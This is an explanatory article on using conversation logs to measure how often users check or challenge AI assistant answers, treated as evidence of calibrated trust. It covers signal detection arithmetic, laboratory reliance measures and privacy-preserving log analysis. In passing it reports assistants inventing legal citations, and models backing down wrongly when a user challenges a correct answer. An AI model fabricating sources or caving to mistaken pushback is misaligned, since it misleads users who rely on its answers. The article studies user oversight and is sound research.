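# User checking in conversation logs as a measure of calibrated trust in AI

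## What counts as checking an AI's answer, and why anyone would count it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent answers to almost any question. Some answers are wrong, and the wrong ones tend to read as smoothly as the right ones, so users have to decide whether to accept each one. Sometimes they ask where a claim comes from or tell the assistant it has made a mistake, and the conversation log records these replies. The scrutiny rate is roughly the share of users' replies that question or dispute an answer in this way. It is appealing because it might show, from existing records, whether people trust an assistant about as much as they should. That would be some evidence of how well the assistant is aligned, meaning how far it acts as its makers and users intend.

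### Three replies to one answer

Suppose someone asks an assistant when applications for a housing grant close, and the assistant answers 14 March. If the user replies, "Good, help me with the cover letter," they are accepting the answer. If they reply, "What are you basing that on?", they are checking it, and if they reply, "Their website has the 7th," they are challenging it.

The three labels follow *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), a study of chatbot conversations by two University of Pittsburgh researchers. A user who checks asks for evidence, the basis for a claim or confirmation, without offering a different answer. A user who challenges disputes the answer, says it contains an error or corrects it. A user who accepts continues with the answer without checking or challenging it. Checking and challenging are both forms of scrutiny, and the scrutiny rate (S) is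 their combined share of eligible replies. A reply is eligible only if the assistant has made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user engages with it. If our applicant had changed the subject, the reply would not have been counted.

The user who wrote "the 7th" has challenged the assistant even if the 7th is wrong, because the label describes what the user did, not who was right. A user who asks how to upload the form has accepted the date, because the question builds on the answer. A user who asks for a source and proposes another date in the same message counts as challenging, because Biswas and Lin give precedence to the stronger act.

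Real replies can be hard to label. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which examines students' conversations with a chatbot, quotes a student in a long geology session who asked "are you sure its not piedmont". The student is asking for confirmation but also names a different answer, so on a strict reading the reply is a challenge, though a very mild one.

### Trust, reliance and the difference between them

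Most later work on trust in machines draws on a review by Lee and See (2004) about autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. *Trust in Automation* defines trust as an attitude: the expectation that a human or machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, so an applicant who believes the assistant's answer of 14 March already trusts it, and starts relying on it when they plan the month around that date.

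Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust above that level, and distrust is trust below it. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) prefer the term undertrust for chatbots, because the result is mostly missed opportunities. Trust also has to match for each kind of question, not just on average. If an assistant gets 90 per cent of definitions right but only 50 per cent of deadlines, and a user asks for equal numbers of each, the assistant is right 70 per cent of the time. A user who puts 70 per cent confidence in every answer is calibrated on average but trusts the deadlines too much and the definitions too little.

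Lee and See use two terms for what this user lacks. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Specificity is how closely that trust follows particular functions of the system, or changes in its capability from moment to moment. From here on, "calibrated trust" means trust that matches the system's reliability case by case, which includes both resolution and specificity.

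People can err by relying on automation too much, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called misuse, or by neglecting or underusing it, which they called disuse. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit the controllers might have brought.

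Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They use "overreliance" to mean accepting output that is wrong, or delegating something that one should not have delegated. A programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole has overrelied, whatever they felt about the tool. So did the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a case that Biswas and Lin recall. They filed court papers citing precedents that an AI system had made up, and a federal court sanctioned them. Accepting an answer is not always overreliance, however. If the grant does close on 14 March, the applicant who went straight to the cover letter did nothing wrong.

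Lee and See explain why one can't infer how much people trust a system from what they do. They borrow a scheme from Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this scheme, so other factors come between it and behaviour. An operator may trust a system and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill matter too. Parasuraman and Riley add that such factors interact, and that people differ so much that it is hard to predict who will use automation at all.

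The same holds for our applicants. One of them half believes the date but accepts it because a meeting starts in ten minutes. Another believes it completely but asks for the source because a colleague will want to see the notice. The log would show a check only from the second applicant, who had less doubt about the date.

### The argument for counting

One reason to count replies is that the alternatives have problems too. Researchers can ask about trust directly in a survey, but they get only people's descriptions of their habits. They can also plant errors in an experiment and see who notices, but the researchers choose the tasks and the stakes are usually low. Logs record what people did with their own questions. The full argument for counting replies needs four premises.

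1. An aligned assistant is honest about its limits.
2. Honest signals help users to doubt the right answers, meaning the ones that deserve doubt.
3. Users who doubt an answer type something that shows it.
4. Logs can therefore reveal well-placed doubt at scale and at little cost.

The safest of these claims is that an aligned assistant is honest about its limits, since this is largely what developers say they are aiming for. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave, asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has similar entries. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Do not lie" and "Express uncertainty" among them, though the second is only a guideline.

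Anthropic's constitution addresses the user's trust as well as the assistant's honesty. It argues that people can depend on an AI system as they depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that their trust is "suitably responsive to whether this trust is warranted". That is very close to calibrated trust, and it makes calibrated trust one of the aims of alignment instead of a separate matter of user education. The link between honesty and the scrutiny rate could still break if a developer tried to change the rate directly, a danger covered in "What happens when the scrutiny rate becomes a target".

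Whether honest signals help people doubt the answers that deserve it is an empirical question. If the assistant adds that the only notice it could find dates from last year, the applicant has a reason to doubt this answer in particular. A general reminder that AI can make mistakes gives no such reason, because it applies equally to every answer. Parasuraman and Riley found an older version of this problem in alarm systems, where false alarms are a common cause of disuse. If an assistant hedged everything, its users might well learn to skip the hedges. The section "Whether visible checking catches errors" covers the evidence on whether users scrutinize the answers that are wrong.

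The step from doubting an answer to typing a check looks like the weakest, because people can doubt an answer and say nothing, or check one they don't doubt. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, disputes the common assumption that more trust means less checking, and argues that checking can be a routine people maintain even with systems they trust.

Visible checks are also hard to interpret because an assistant that makes its claims easy to verify could draw fewer of them than one that only sounds well sourced. Biswas and Lin distinguish an answer that merely mentions an official notice from one that links to it. A user who wants to see the notice has to ask for it if it is only mentioned, but can open a link without typing anything. "How often chatbot users check and challenge answers" and "How users of coding agents approve, interrupt and correct" cover how often users express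 doubt in practice, and "What else moves the scrutiny rate, and how to separate it out" covers causes of typed scrutiny that are unrelated to trust.

The last premise depends partly on engineering. No team of people can read millions of conversations, and users would have good reason to object if one tried. Someone has to process the logs without exposing the people in them, and a program has to distinguish checks from challenges with tolerable accuracy. "How conversation logs are analysed without exposing users" and "How a user's reply is labelled as accepting, checking or challenging" cover these two requirements. But establishing that doubts are "well-placed" takes more than engineering. A single percentage combines doubts about right answers with doubts about wrong ones, and the arithmetic in "What a scrutiny rate can and cannot say about calibrated trust" shows how much this obscures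 the difference.

### A fact about users or a fact about the model

Suppose all this works, and an assistant's scrutiny rate falls by half over a year. Users may have grown complacent, or may never have learned to question a machine. Alternatively, the model may make fewer mistakes than before, or it may make just as many but they look more plausible.

Anthropic's *AI fluency index* uses counts of this kind to measure users' skill. It looks at how people work with Claude and treats checking facts and questioning the model's reasoning as signs of "discernment", one of several skills that a competent user should have. On that reading, a low count means that users need better training. This is a legitimate use of the counts, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result because it runs courses for its users.

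The other reading is the one that matters for alignment. It concerns whether the model makes its errors easy to notice, which is a narrower question than whether users are sceptical. A low number would then be a reason to change the model, for example by having it state uncertainty more plainly or provide links that people can open. Biswas and Lin lean towards this reading when they suggest that their account can inform evaluations of whether an assistant makes its claims inspectable.

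A single rate from a single product cannot show whether the users or the model explain it. Patent lawyers might catch most of an assistant's errors even if its answers hid them well, and hurried teenagers might miss errors even if the assistant flagged every doubtful line. Only a comparison can help separate the two explanations. If similar users bring similar tasks to two models and scrutinise one of them more, the difference probably has something to do with the models, though it may reflect how many errors they make as much as how visible those errors are. If two groups of users bring similar tasks to one model and one group scrutinises it more, the difference probably lies with the users.

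### What a log holds and what it leaves out

Both readings also depend on what the log records. A conversation log stores the user's messages and the assistant's answers in order. Depending on the product, it may also include the model's name and the links or sources that came with an answer. The logs that Biswas and Lin used do not record whether anyone clicked on a source or looked something up elsewhere, and no log records what the user privately thought or later did with the answer.

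A good deal of checking happens outside the conversation log. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) described comparing a chatbot's answers with web search results. Students in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* compared answers with lecture notes and textbooks, and tested code by running it. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* notes that users may show drafts to colleagues instead of questioning Claude in the conversation. In a guide to discernment for its users, Anthropic acknowledges that discernment is hard to study directly for this reason.

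Some outside checks still show up in the log. Suppose our applicant opens the grant's website before replying. If the site gives the 7th, the applicant may come back and say so, and the log records a challenge. If the site confirms 14 March, the next message is about the cover letter, and the log records an acceptance. The check is therefore visible only when the assistant was wrong, which would be useful to someone looking for well-placed doubt. But this depends on the applicant coming back. Biswas and Lin pair each answer with the user's next message, so they don't count an applicant who finds the right date on the website and closes the chat.

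## What a scrutiny rate can and cannot say about calibrated trust

Even if logs had none of these gaps, so that every doubt a user felt led to a typed check or challenge and every reply got the right label, the scrutiny rate would still count doubts about right answers together with doubts about wrong ones. Simple algebra shows how much this hides.

### One number, three unknowns

Take all the eligible replies in a log, and suppose that a share e of the answers behind them is wrong. Users scrutinise a share h of the wrong answers (the hit rate) and a share f of the right ones (the false-alarm rate). The scrutiny rate adds the two groups in proportion to their size:

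S = e·h + (1 − e)·f

"False alarm" is only a label here, since asking for the source of a right answer can be perfectly sensible.

The log supplies S. It does not supply e, h or f, because nobody has marked the answers as right or wrong, and one equation cannot fix three unknowns. Even if the developer knows e from separate tests, two unknowns remain and there is still only one equation. (Marking the logged answers themselves would help, and "What else moves the scrutiny rate, and how to separate it out" discusses how one might estimate h and f that way.)

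Two imaginary assistants, systems A and B, are each wrong 10 per cent of the time. System A's users scrutinise 80 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. System B's users scrutinise 17 per cent of its answers, whether right or wrong. The table shows the results per 1,000 answers for both systems and for a later version of system A.

| | Wrong answers | Wrong answers scrutinised | Right answers scrutinised | Scrutiny rate | Wrong and unscrutinised |
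|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A (e = 10%, h = 80%, f = 10%) | 100 | 80 | 90 | 17% | 20 |
| System B (e = 10%, h = 17%, f = 17%) | 100 | 17 | 153 | 17% | 83 |
| System A with fewer errors (e = 2%, h = 80%, f = 10%) | 20 | 16 | 98 | 11.4% | 4 |

Both systems have a scrutiny rate of 17 per cent, but 2 per cent of A's answers are wrong and unscrutinised, compared with 8.3 per cent of B's. More extreme cases are possible. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the same scrutiny rate is consistent with users who question no errors (h = 0, f = 18.9 per cent), users who question every error (h = 100 per cent, f = 7.8 per cent), and anything in between.

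A very low scrutiny rate is more informative. If S is smaller than e, users cannot have scrutinised every wrong answer, even if they scrutinised only wrong ones. With an error rate of 10 per cent and a scrutiny rate of 3 per cent, users scrutinised at most 30 per cent of the wrong answers (h), and at least 7 per cent of all answers are wrong and unscrutinised. This is about the only firm conclusion that S and e allow, and it is no more reliable than the estimate of e.

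A scrutiny rate that matches an assistant's error rate shows only that the overall level of doubt is about right, which falls short of calibrated trust. Suppose an assistant is wrong 10 per cent of the time and users question 10 per cent of its answers. They may be questioning exactly the answers that are wrong, but they would produce the same rate by questioning one answer in ten at random. In that case, 9 per cent of all answers would be wrong and go unquestioned.

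One research prototype shows that comparing two summary numbers is awkward, even with far more data than a log holds. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimated each user's trust and the model's trustworthiness, then subtracted one from the other. The trust estimate came mainly from whether users adopted the answers, and the trustworthiness estimate from observers' notes. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial and legal tasks. The model's starting score of 0.925 came from a general knowledge benchmark unrelated to those tasks, so every session opened with the label "under-trust" before the user had seen an answer. The model's score dropped on 25 occasions, usually because the experimenters had planted a flaw, and on 16 of them the estimate of the user's trust did not move. Ding and colleagues conclude that a test of calibration should use the underlying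 evidence, because the difference between two scores loses too much of it. Their study was a demonstration of the software, so the counts are weak evidence about users in general.

Changes in the scrutiny rate over time are no easier to interpret. Suppose system A's developer releases a better model that is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, and users still scrutinise 80 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones. The scrutiny rate drops from 17 to 11.4 per cent. Users are as good as ever at telling right answers from wrong ones, and fewer errors get past them, but someone watching the rate might well conclude that they had grown complacent.

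If system B improved by the same amount, its rate would stay at 17 per cent, because its users can't tell wrong answers from right ones. In general, when e changes and users' habits do not, S changes by h − f times the change in e. A steady rate through a big improvement in the model could therefore be a bad sign, although it looks like continued vigilance.

### Telling errors apart and being ready to doubt

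Signal detection theory is a standard way in psychology to separate the two things that h and f mix together. It describes how people pick out a signal from noise, as when a radiologist looks for a tumour on a scan. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to people who oversee AI systems and have to spot inaccurate or unfair outputs. In our case the signal is a wrong answer, and the user reports it by checking or challenging.

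The theory supposes that every answer arouses some amount of suspicion. Wrong answers arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, because some errors look fine and some true statements look odd. The user questions any answer whose suspicion passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a higher c means a user who is slower to doubt. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use the usual formulas:

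d′ = Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(h) + Φ⁻¹(f)]

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. System A's users have a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of about 0.2, while System B's users have a d′ of zero and a c of about 0.95.

Now suppose a news story about AI errors makes A's users more suspicious of every answer. Their d′ stays at 2.1, meaning they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their threshold drops, so they scrutinise 90 per cent of wrong answers and 20 per cent of right ones. The scrutiny rate rises from 17 to 27 per cent. They miss half as many errors as before but question twice as many right answers.

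Peh and colleagues work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of how well people use AI. If the test counted only the errors a candidate caught, a candidate who flagged everything would get full marks. They therefore place true but surprising statements beside the errors and count false alarms as well. A log analyst who treats a high scrutiny rate as good news has the same problem, because the rate counts checks without showing which of the checked statements were false.

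In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting fake videos. When a person's own judgement differed from the AI's advice, people adopted the advice 34 per cent of the time if it was right and rejected it 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Berger and colleagues count accepting right advice as the hit, so we have to restate their figures as rejection rates to compare them with ours. People rejected 80 per cent of wrong advice and 66 per cent of right advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.4 for telling the two apart.

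That is far below the 2.1 for system A's users. Rejecting a diagnosis is different from asking a chatbot for its source, and these figures leave out every case where the person already agreed with the AI. Still, they suggest that people can doubt an AI often and yet be quite poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### What happens after the doubt

A user can question a wrong answer and still end up believing it. Let r be the chance that scrutiny of a wrong answer leads the user to reject it. The share of all answers that are wrong and accepted is then

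e(1 − h·r)

If r is 100 per cent, system A's users accept errors in 2 per cent of answers, as before. If r is 50 per cent, they accept errors in 6 per cent. If r falls to about 21 per cent, they do no better than system B's users would if those users rejected every error they questioned. The scrutiny rate is the same in all three cases.

r can be low for ordinary reasons. Our grant applicant may ask what the 14 March deadline is based on and get a confident reply that cites last year's notice. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) saw participants hesitate over planted misinformation, ask follow-up questions and adopt it anyway. The section "Whether visible checking catches errors" covers the evidence on how common this is.

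The value of r probably also depends on the kind of scrutiny. A user who challenges a date by writing "Their website has the 7th" has usually already rejected the AI's answer of the 14th, whereas a user who checks it by asking for a source is still deciding. If one product's users mostly check and another's mostly challenge, the two products could have the same scrutiny rate even though their users accept quite different numbers of errors. This is a reason to report checking and challenging separately before adding them up.

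The formula counts every unscrutinised error as an accepted one, so it overstates the harm when people check answers outside the conversation. It also omits the risk that scrutiny can replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the applicant raises a false alarm about a correct date and the assistant backs down, they lose the right answer as well as a minute of typing. Liu and colleagues list a tendency to back down wrongly when challenged among the known faults of conversational models.

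### When a check is worth making

So far a high h has looked like a good thing and a high f like a bad one. But checking takes time, and some errors hardly matter. A sensible user would check an answer when

perceived chance of error × chance that the check finds it × loss if the error slips through > cost of checking

Suppose that asking for a source takes one minute and would expose a wrong deadline half the time. An applicant who would lose 20 hours of work by missing the deadline should check if the chance of error is above one in 600. Someone who is only curious about the scheme and would lose two minutes at most shouldn't check unless the answer is certain to be wrong. Both may correctly believe that the assistant gets 5 per cent of deadlines wrong, in which case their trust is equally well calibrated even though only the applicant should check.

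Trust enters this rule only through the perceived chance of error. The other terms depend on the task and on how easy the product makes checking. People seem to respond to those terms. According to the background review in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), people rely more on an AI when checking its output takes a lot of effort. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people are less likely to overrely when the stakes are high, as with an email to one's boss, than when they are labelling the mood of a tweet.

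In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out what the rule implies when the user also chooses how long to check. In the main example, a worker needs five minutes on average to find an error if there is one. Repairing it takes ten minutes, and missing it means losing ten hours later. Checking then saves time on average only if more than about 0.85 per cent of drafts contain an error. If 10 per cent do, the worker should check each draft for about 12 minutes. If a better model lowers the rate to 2 per cent, about four minutes is enough.

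In both cases the worker lets an error through in the same 0.85 per cent of drafts. As long as checking is still worthwhile, a better model saves time but doesn't change the number of missed errors. Lijo therefore expects a worker whose trust is well calibrated to check less while still missing errors at the same low rate, a pattern that would alarm most managers. The result depends on a particular assumption about how quickly people find errors, and it holds only roughly under others.

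In the model, a worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner, but loses about 33 minutes overall once the extra errors are dealt with. This assumes that more than about 8.5 per cent of drafts contain an error. A worker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are wastes only about seven minutes. Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, with no human participants. When its instructions gave a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

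In Peh and colleagues' signal-detection form of the rule, the evidence a user needs before doubting an answer should rise with the odds that the answer is right. For system A, those odds are 9 to 1 with the old model, which is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and 49 to 1 with the new one, which is wrong 2 per cent of the time. If A's users had set their threshold perfectly for the old model and now reset it for the new one, with the same d′ and the same costs, they should scrutinise about 52 per cent of wrong answers and 2 per cent of right ones. Their overall scrutiny rate should then fall to about 3 per cent.

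If users had kept their old habits, the scrutiny rate would have been 11.4 per cent and fewer errors would have got through. But they would have questioned nearly a tenth of all answers for no benefit, which at these costs is worse overall. Even h is therefore not a pure measure of quality, because a well-calibrated user of a better model may catch a smaller share of its mistakes. No fixed scrutiny rate is ideal across products, or even for one product from year to year.

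The perceived chance of error can also drift. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. The simulation assumes, plausibly, that users learn how reliable the AI really is only when they verify, and otherwise get a noisier and more favorable impression. A user who stops checking because the assistant has been reliable also stops collecting the evidence that would show if it became unreliable.

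### How laboratory studies measure reliance

Laboratory researchers avoid much of this trouble by designing experiments so that they know which advice is wrong and what the person would have answered without it, neither of which a log records. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), for example, participants answered a multiple-choice logic question on their own, then saw an AI system's answer and could change theirs.

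The simplest measure from such a study is the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's advice. It includes people who would have given the same answer anyway, so it can be high even when nobody relied on the AI. The switch fraction avoids this by counting how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice measures what fraction of the way a person moves from their first estimate to the AI's. If someone guesses 200, sees advice of 300 and settles on 225, the weight is 0.25.

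All three measure how much the advice influenced people, regardless of whether it was good or bad. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that eight reported agreement and eight reported switching. They point out that neither measure shows whether the reliance was appropriate. The scrutiny rate has the same weakness. It also doesn't record the user's answer before seeing the advice, which is needed to interpret switching.

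Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed using two numbers instead of one. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the advice when they were wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their own answer when they were right at first and the advice was wrong. Cases where the AI confirms the person's first answer don't count, because they don't show whom the person relied on.

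In one experiment, 200 people had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, participants switched to the AI's advice in 29.6 per cent of the relevant cases when it was right, and kept their own answer in 71.9 per cent when it was wrong. A second group also saw the words behind the AI's classification highlighted. They switched to right advice more often, in 38.9 per cent of cases, but kept their own answer against wrong advice at nearly the same rate, 69.5 per cent. An overall count of agreement would have shown only that people followed the AI more often.

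Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9 per cent of cases in which people resisted wrong advice as a sign that they could recognise it. The result looks much less impressive in signal-detection terms. Without explanations, people switched to right advice in only 29.6 per cent of cases, so they resisted it in the other 70.4 per cent, almost as often as they resisted wrong advice. We need both rates to see that people were more stubborn than discerning.

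A score that combines the two numbers can rise without anyone getting better at spotting bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they also led people to follow both right and wrong advice more often, by amounts that did not differ measurably. When most of the advice is right, following all of it more often can raise the combined score.

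Schemmer and colleagues note that people can't reach perfect scores on both measures, because random errors leave no pattern to notice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore compares people with the best result possible from combining the person's own information with the AI's. The same caution applies to h. If an assistant invents a deadline that looks exactly like a real one and gives no sign of doubt, the fault lies with the assistant, and a user who doesn't notice the error may have done nothing wrong.

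### Why open-ended chat is harder to measure

These laboratory measures assume that a person already has a view before seeing advice and making a decision. Chatbot users often ask because they have no view. Ibrahim and colleagues give three more reasons why the measures fail with language models.

Calibrated trust is hard to measure in conversation logs for three reasons. First, a conversation has no single moment of decision. A user asks, refines and asks again, and an early suggestion can shape how they frame the problem before they accept or reject anything. Second, an answer can be partly right, and users can rely on some of it while rejecting the rest. Third, people use the same assistant for facts, fiction and personal advice, and many of these uses have no agreed standard for a correct answer.

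Some of these objections don't apply to the scrutiny rate, since it needs no first answer from the user and leaves out replies to answers without a checkable claim or recommendation. But partly right answers are still a problem. Suppose the assistant makes ten claims about the grant, gets the income limit wrong, and the user asks for the source of the deadline, which is right. This is a hit if we count by answer, because the user questioned an answer that contained an error. If we count by claim, the question about the deadline is a false alarm and the unquestioned income limit is a miss. Since long answers are common, h and f could vary a lot depending on whether we count answers or claims, and anyone who reports them should say which they counted.

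Ibrahim and colleagues propose other measures for each difficulty. For long conversations, they would track how much of the assistant's output the user adopts from turn to turn. For partly right answers, they would compare the user's draft with the final text, sentence by sentence or paragraph by paragraph. Where there is no agreed right answer, they would ask whether the user achieved their goal, if necessary days or weeks later. Overreliance then means relying on the model and not getting the desired outcome. That definition makes sense for a travel plan, but it allows luck to affect whether reliance counts as appropriate. An applicant who accepts a correct deadline without checking it counts as relying appropriately, while one who does everything well but loses out to a stronger application may not.

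Users can also mistake fluent writing for accuracy. To address this, Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking how users verify answers and plotting a calibration curve of how often people rely on the model against how often it is correct. They say little about how to draw the curve, but its simplest form needs only two points, one for wrong answers and one for right answers. For system A, users leave 20 per cent of wrong answers and 90 per cent of right ones unquestioned, so the line between the points is steep. For system B, they leave 83 per cent of each unquestioned, so the line is flat. The average height of the line, weighted by how common right and wrong answers are, is 83 per cent for both systems. This average equals 100 per cent minus the scrutiny rate, so the scrutiny rate doesn't measure the slope, which is what matters for calibrated trust.

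To draw the curve, researchers have to know which answers are wrong, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest controlled studies with planted errors. When Peh and colleagues tried to plant errors by telling their model to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, it refused every time, so they used a program to insert the errors into its drafts. These errors may be easier or harder to notice than the ones a model makes by itself.

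Values of h and f from a study with many planted errors may also not carry over to everyday use. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was right about 86 per cent of the time, but they picked the reviews so that half of the advice participants saw was wrong, which gave them enough errors to study. Any participant who noticed had good reason to doubt the advice more readily than they would with an assistant that is wrong 2 per cent of the time.

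## How conversation logs are analysed without exposing users

A scrutiny rate has to come from real conversations, which can include things users would not want a stranger to read. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) had a model grade 5,000 conversations with Claude for private details. About 10 per cent contained something that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation. A company therefore has to count checks and challenges without letting people browse its logs, but outsiders need some access to verify the numbers.

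### How Clio turns conversations into counts

Anthropic built Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, in 2024. The tool is designed to analyse conversation logs without exposing users. It would process the grant applicant's conversation about the deadline as follows.

1. A small model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Anthropic calls each answer a facet. The model has instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details, so this facet might read "The user wanted help applying for housing support". Ordinary code supplies simpler facets, such as the number of messages.
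2. A second program converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts the summaries into groups.
3. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model names and describes each remaining group. It sees 50 summaries from inside the group and the 50 nearest ones from outside, which helps it to pick out what the group has in common.
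5. Another model grades each description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and the system removes those that give away private information.
6. A model proposes broader categories, assigns each group to the best fit and repeats the process, until a few dozen headings cover thousands of groups.

The raw conversations stay on restricted servers, and analysts see the name, description and size of each group of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, which is cheap enough to repeat every week.

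Staff read 200 conversations alongside their summaries and judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate. The inaccurate ones usually left out some of the requests in long conversations on several topics. On average, about 3 per cent of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there. Tamkin and colleagues also tested the whole pipeline on 19,476 artificial conversations, which they generated on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94 per cent under the right topic, compared with 5 per cent expected from guessing, and its accuracy varied little between languages, but on a second set about harmful subjects, accuracy was 84 per cent.

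In the privacy test, the share of the 5,000 graded conversations that contained private details fell from about 10 per cent to 1.5 per cent after the model summarised them. Later in the pipeline, the grading model gave nearly all the group descriptions, which are what analysts see, a score of 5 and none a score below 4. The grading model had also correctly sorted 98 per cent of 1,237 test descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details.

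Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge many limits to Clio. Its model may invent things or miss sarcasm, which matters here because "oh sure, the 14th" counts as a challenge only if the model detects the sarcasm. Clio can't establish what a user intended or did afterwards, and it can't show that a behaviour is absent. It also misses rare behaviour, because it reports only what many conversations share. They describe its output as a starting point that needs other evidence before anyone acts on it.

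### Putting a yes/no question to the logs

Calculating a scrutiny rate doesn't require most of these steps. Clio already had a screening step in which the model reads a conversation and answers a question about it with only "Yes" or "No". Anthropic used it before the 2024 US elections to find conversations about politics. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the system now tallies the answers to multiple-choice and numerical questions without grouping or naming. An analyst could ask "Did the user check a fact?", get the share of conversations marked "yes", and break it down by topic.

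That share differs from the scrutiny rate because Clio works on whole conversations, while the scrutiny rate counts replies. If users scrutinise 5 per cent of the answers they engage with, independently each time, a conversation with two eligible replies has about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one check or challenge, and one with 20 has a 64 per cent chance. The "yes" share would therefore rise if conversations got longer, even if users were no more doubtful. It would be better to ask for the number of eligible replies in each conversation and the number that check or challenge, then divide the second total by the first.

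The choice of sample can also shift the result. For some studies, Anthropic sampled conversations at random. For others, it sampled the assistant's outputs at random and took the conversations they came from, which gives long conversations more weight. Anyone comparing two published rates needs to know which method produced each one.

The wording of the question is a bigger danger. A user who pastes in an essay and asks Claude to check the dates wants a fact checked, but hasn't doubted anything the assistant said. A model could still reasonably answer "yes" to "Did the user check a fact?", and the total wouldn't reveal the error. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations. Anthropic had one set of results removed from a study by University of Oxford researchers because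 it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions.

Anthropic also warns that a model forced to judge every conversation will do so even with almost no evidence. A question about checking should therefore offer "no checkable claim" as an answer, which would also keep ineligible replies out of the denominator. The accuracy figures from 2024 apply to questions about a conversation's topic, and Anthropic says they should not be cited for judgements about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state. Whether a user was questioning an answer seems closer to those judgements than to a topic, so we can infer little about it from the 94 per cent figure. "How a user's reply is labelled as accepting, checking or challenging" covers how well models make that judgement.

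### Other ways into the conversations

OpenAI used a more direct method in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025). According to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a tool first strips personal details from the messages. Five model-based classifiers then assign labels from fixed lists, the longest of which has 333 entries, and OpenAI publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. One classifier judges from the user's next message whether they seem satisfied, which is similar to what a checking classifier would do. Chatterji and colleagues tested their classifiers against human labels on public conversations and did not read users' messages for the study.

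Fixed labels suit a scrutiny rate because the analyst decides in advance what to count and can count the same thing next year. Anthropic's tool produces different groups when run twice on the same data, so Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is and open-ended groups for understanding what those categories contain.

The public conversations come from a handful of collections. WildChat contains about a million conversations with OpenAI's models. Its users got free access in return for agreeing that their chats could be recorded and released. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where visitors try and compare models, under terms of use that allow the release of their conversations. ShareChat contains conversations that people made public through the share links of several chatbot products. These users chose to publish their conversations, but that is not quite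 the same as agreeing to take part in research.

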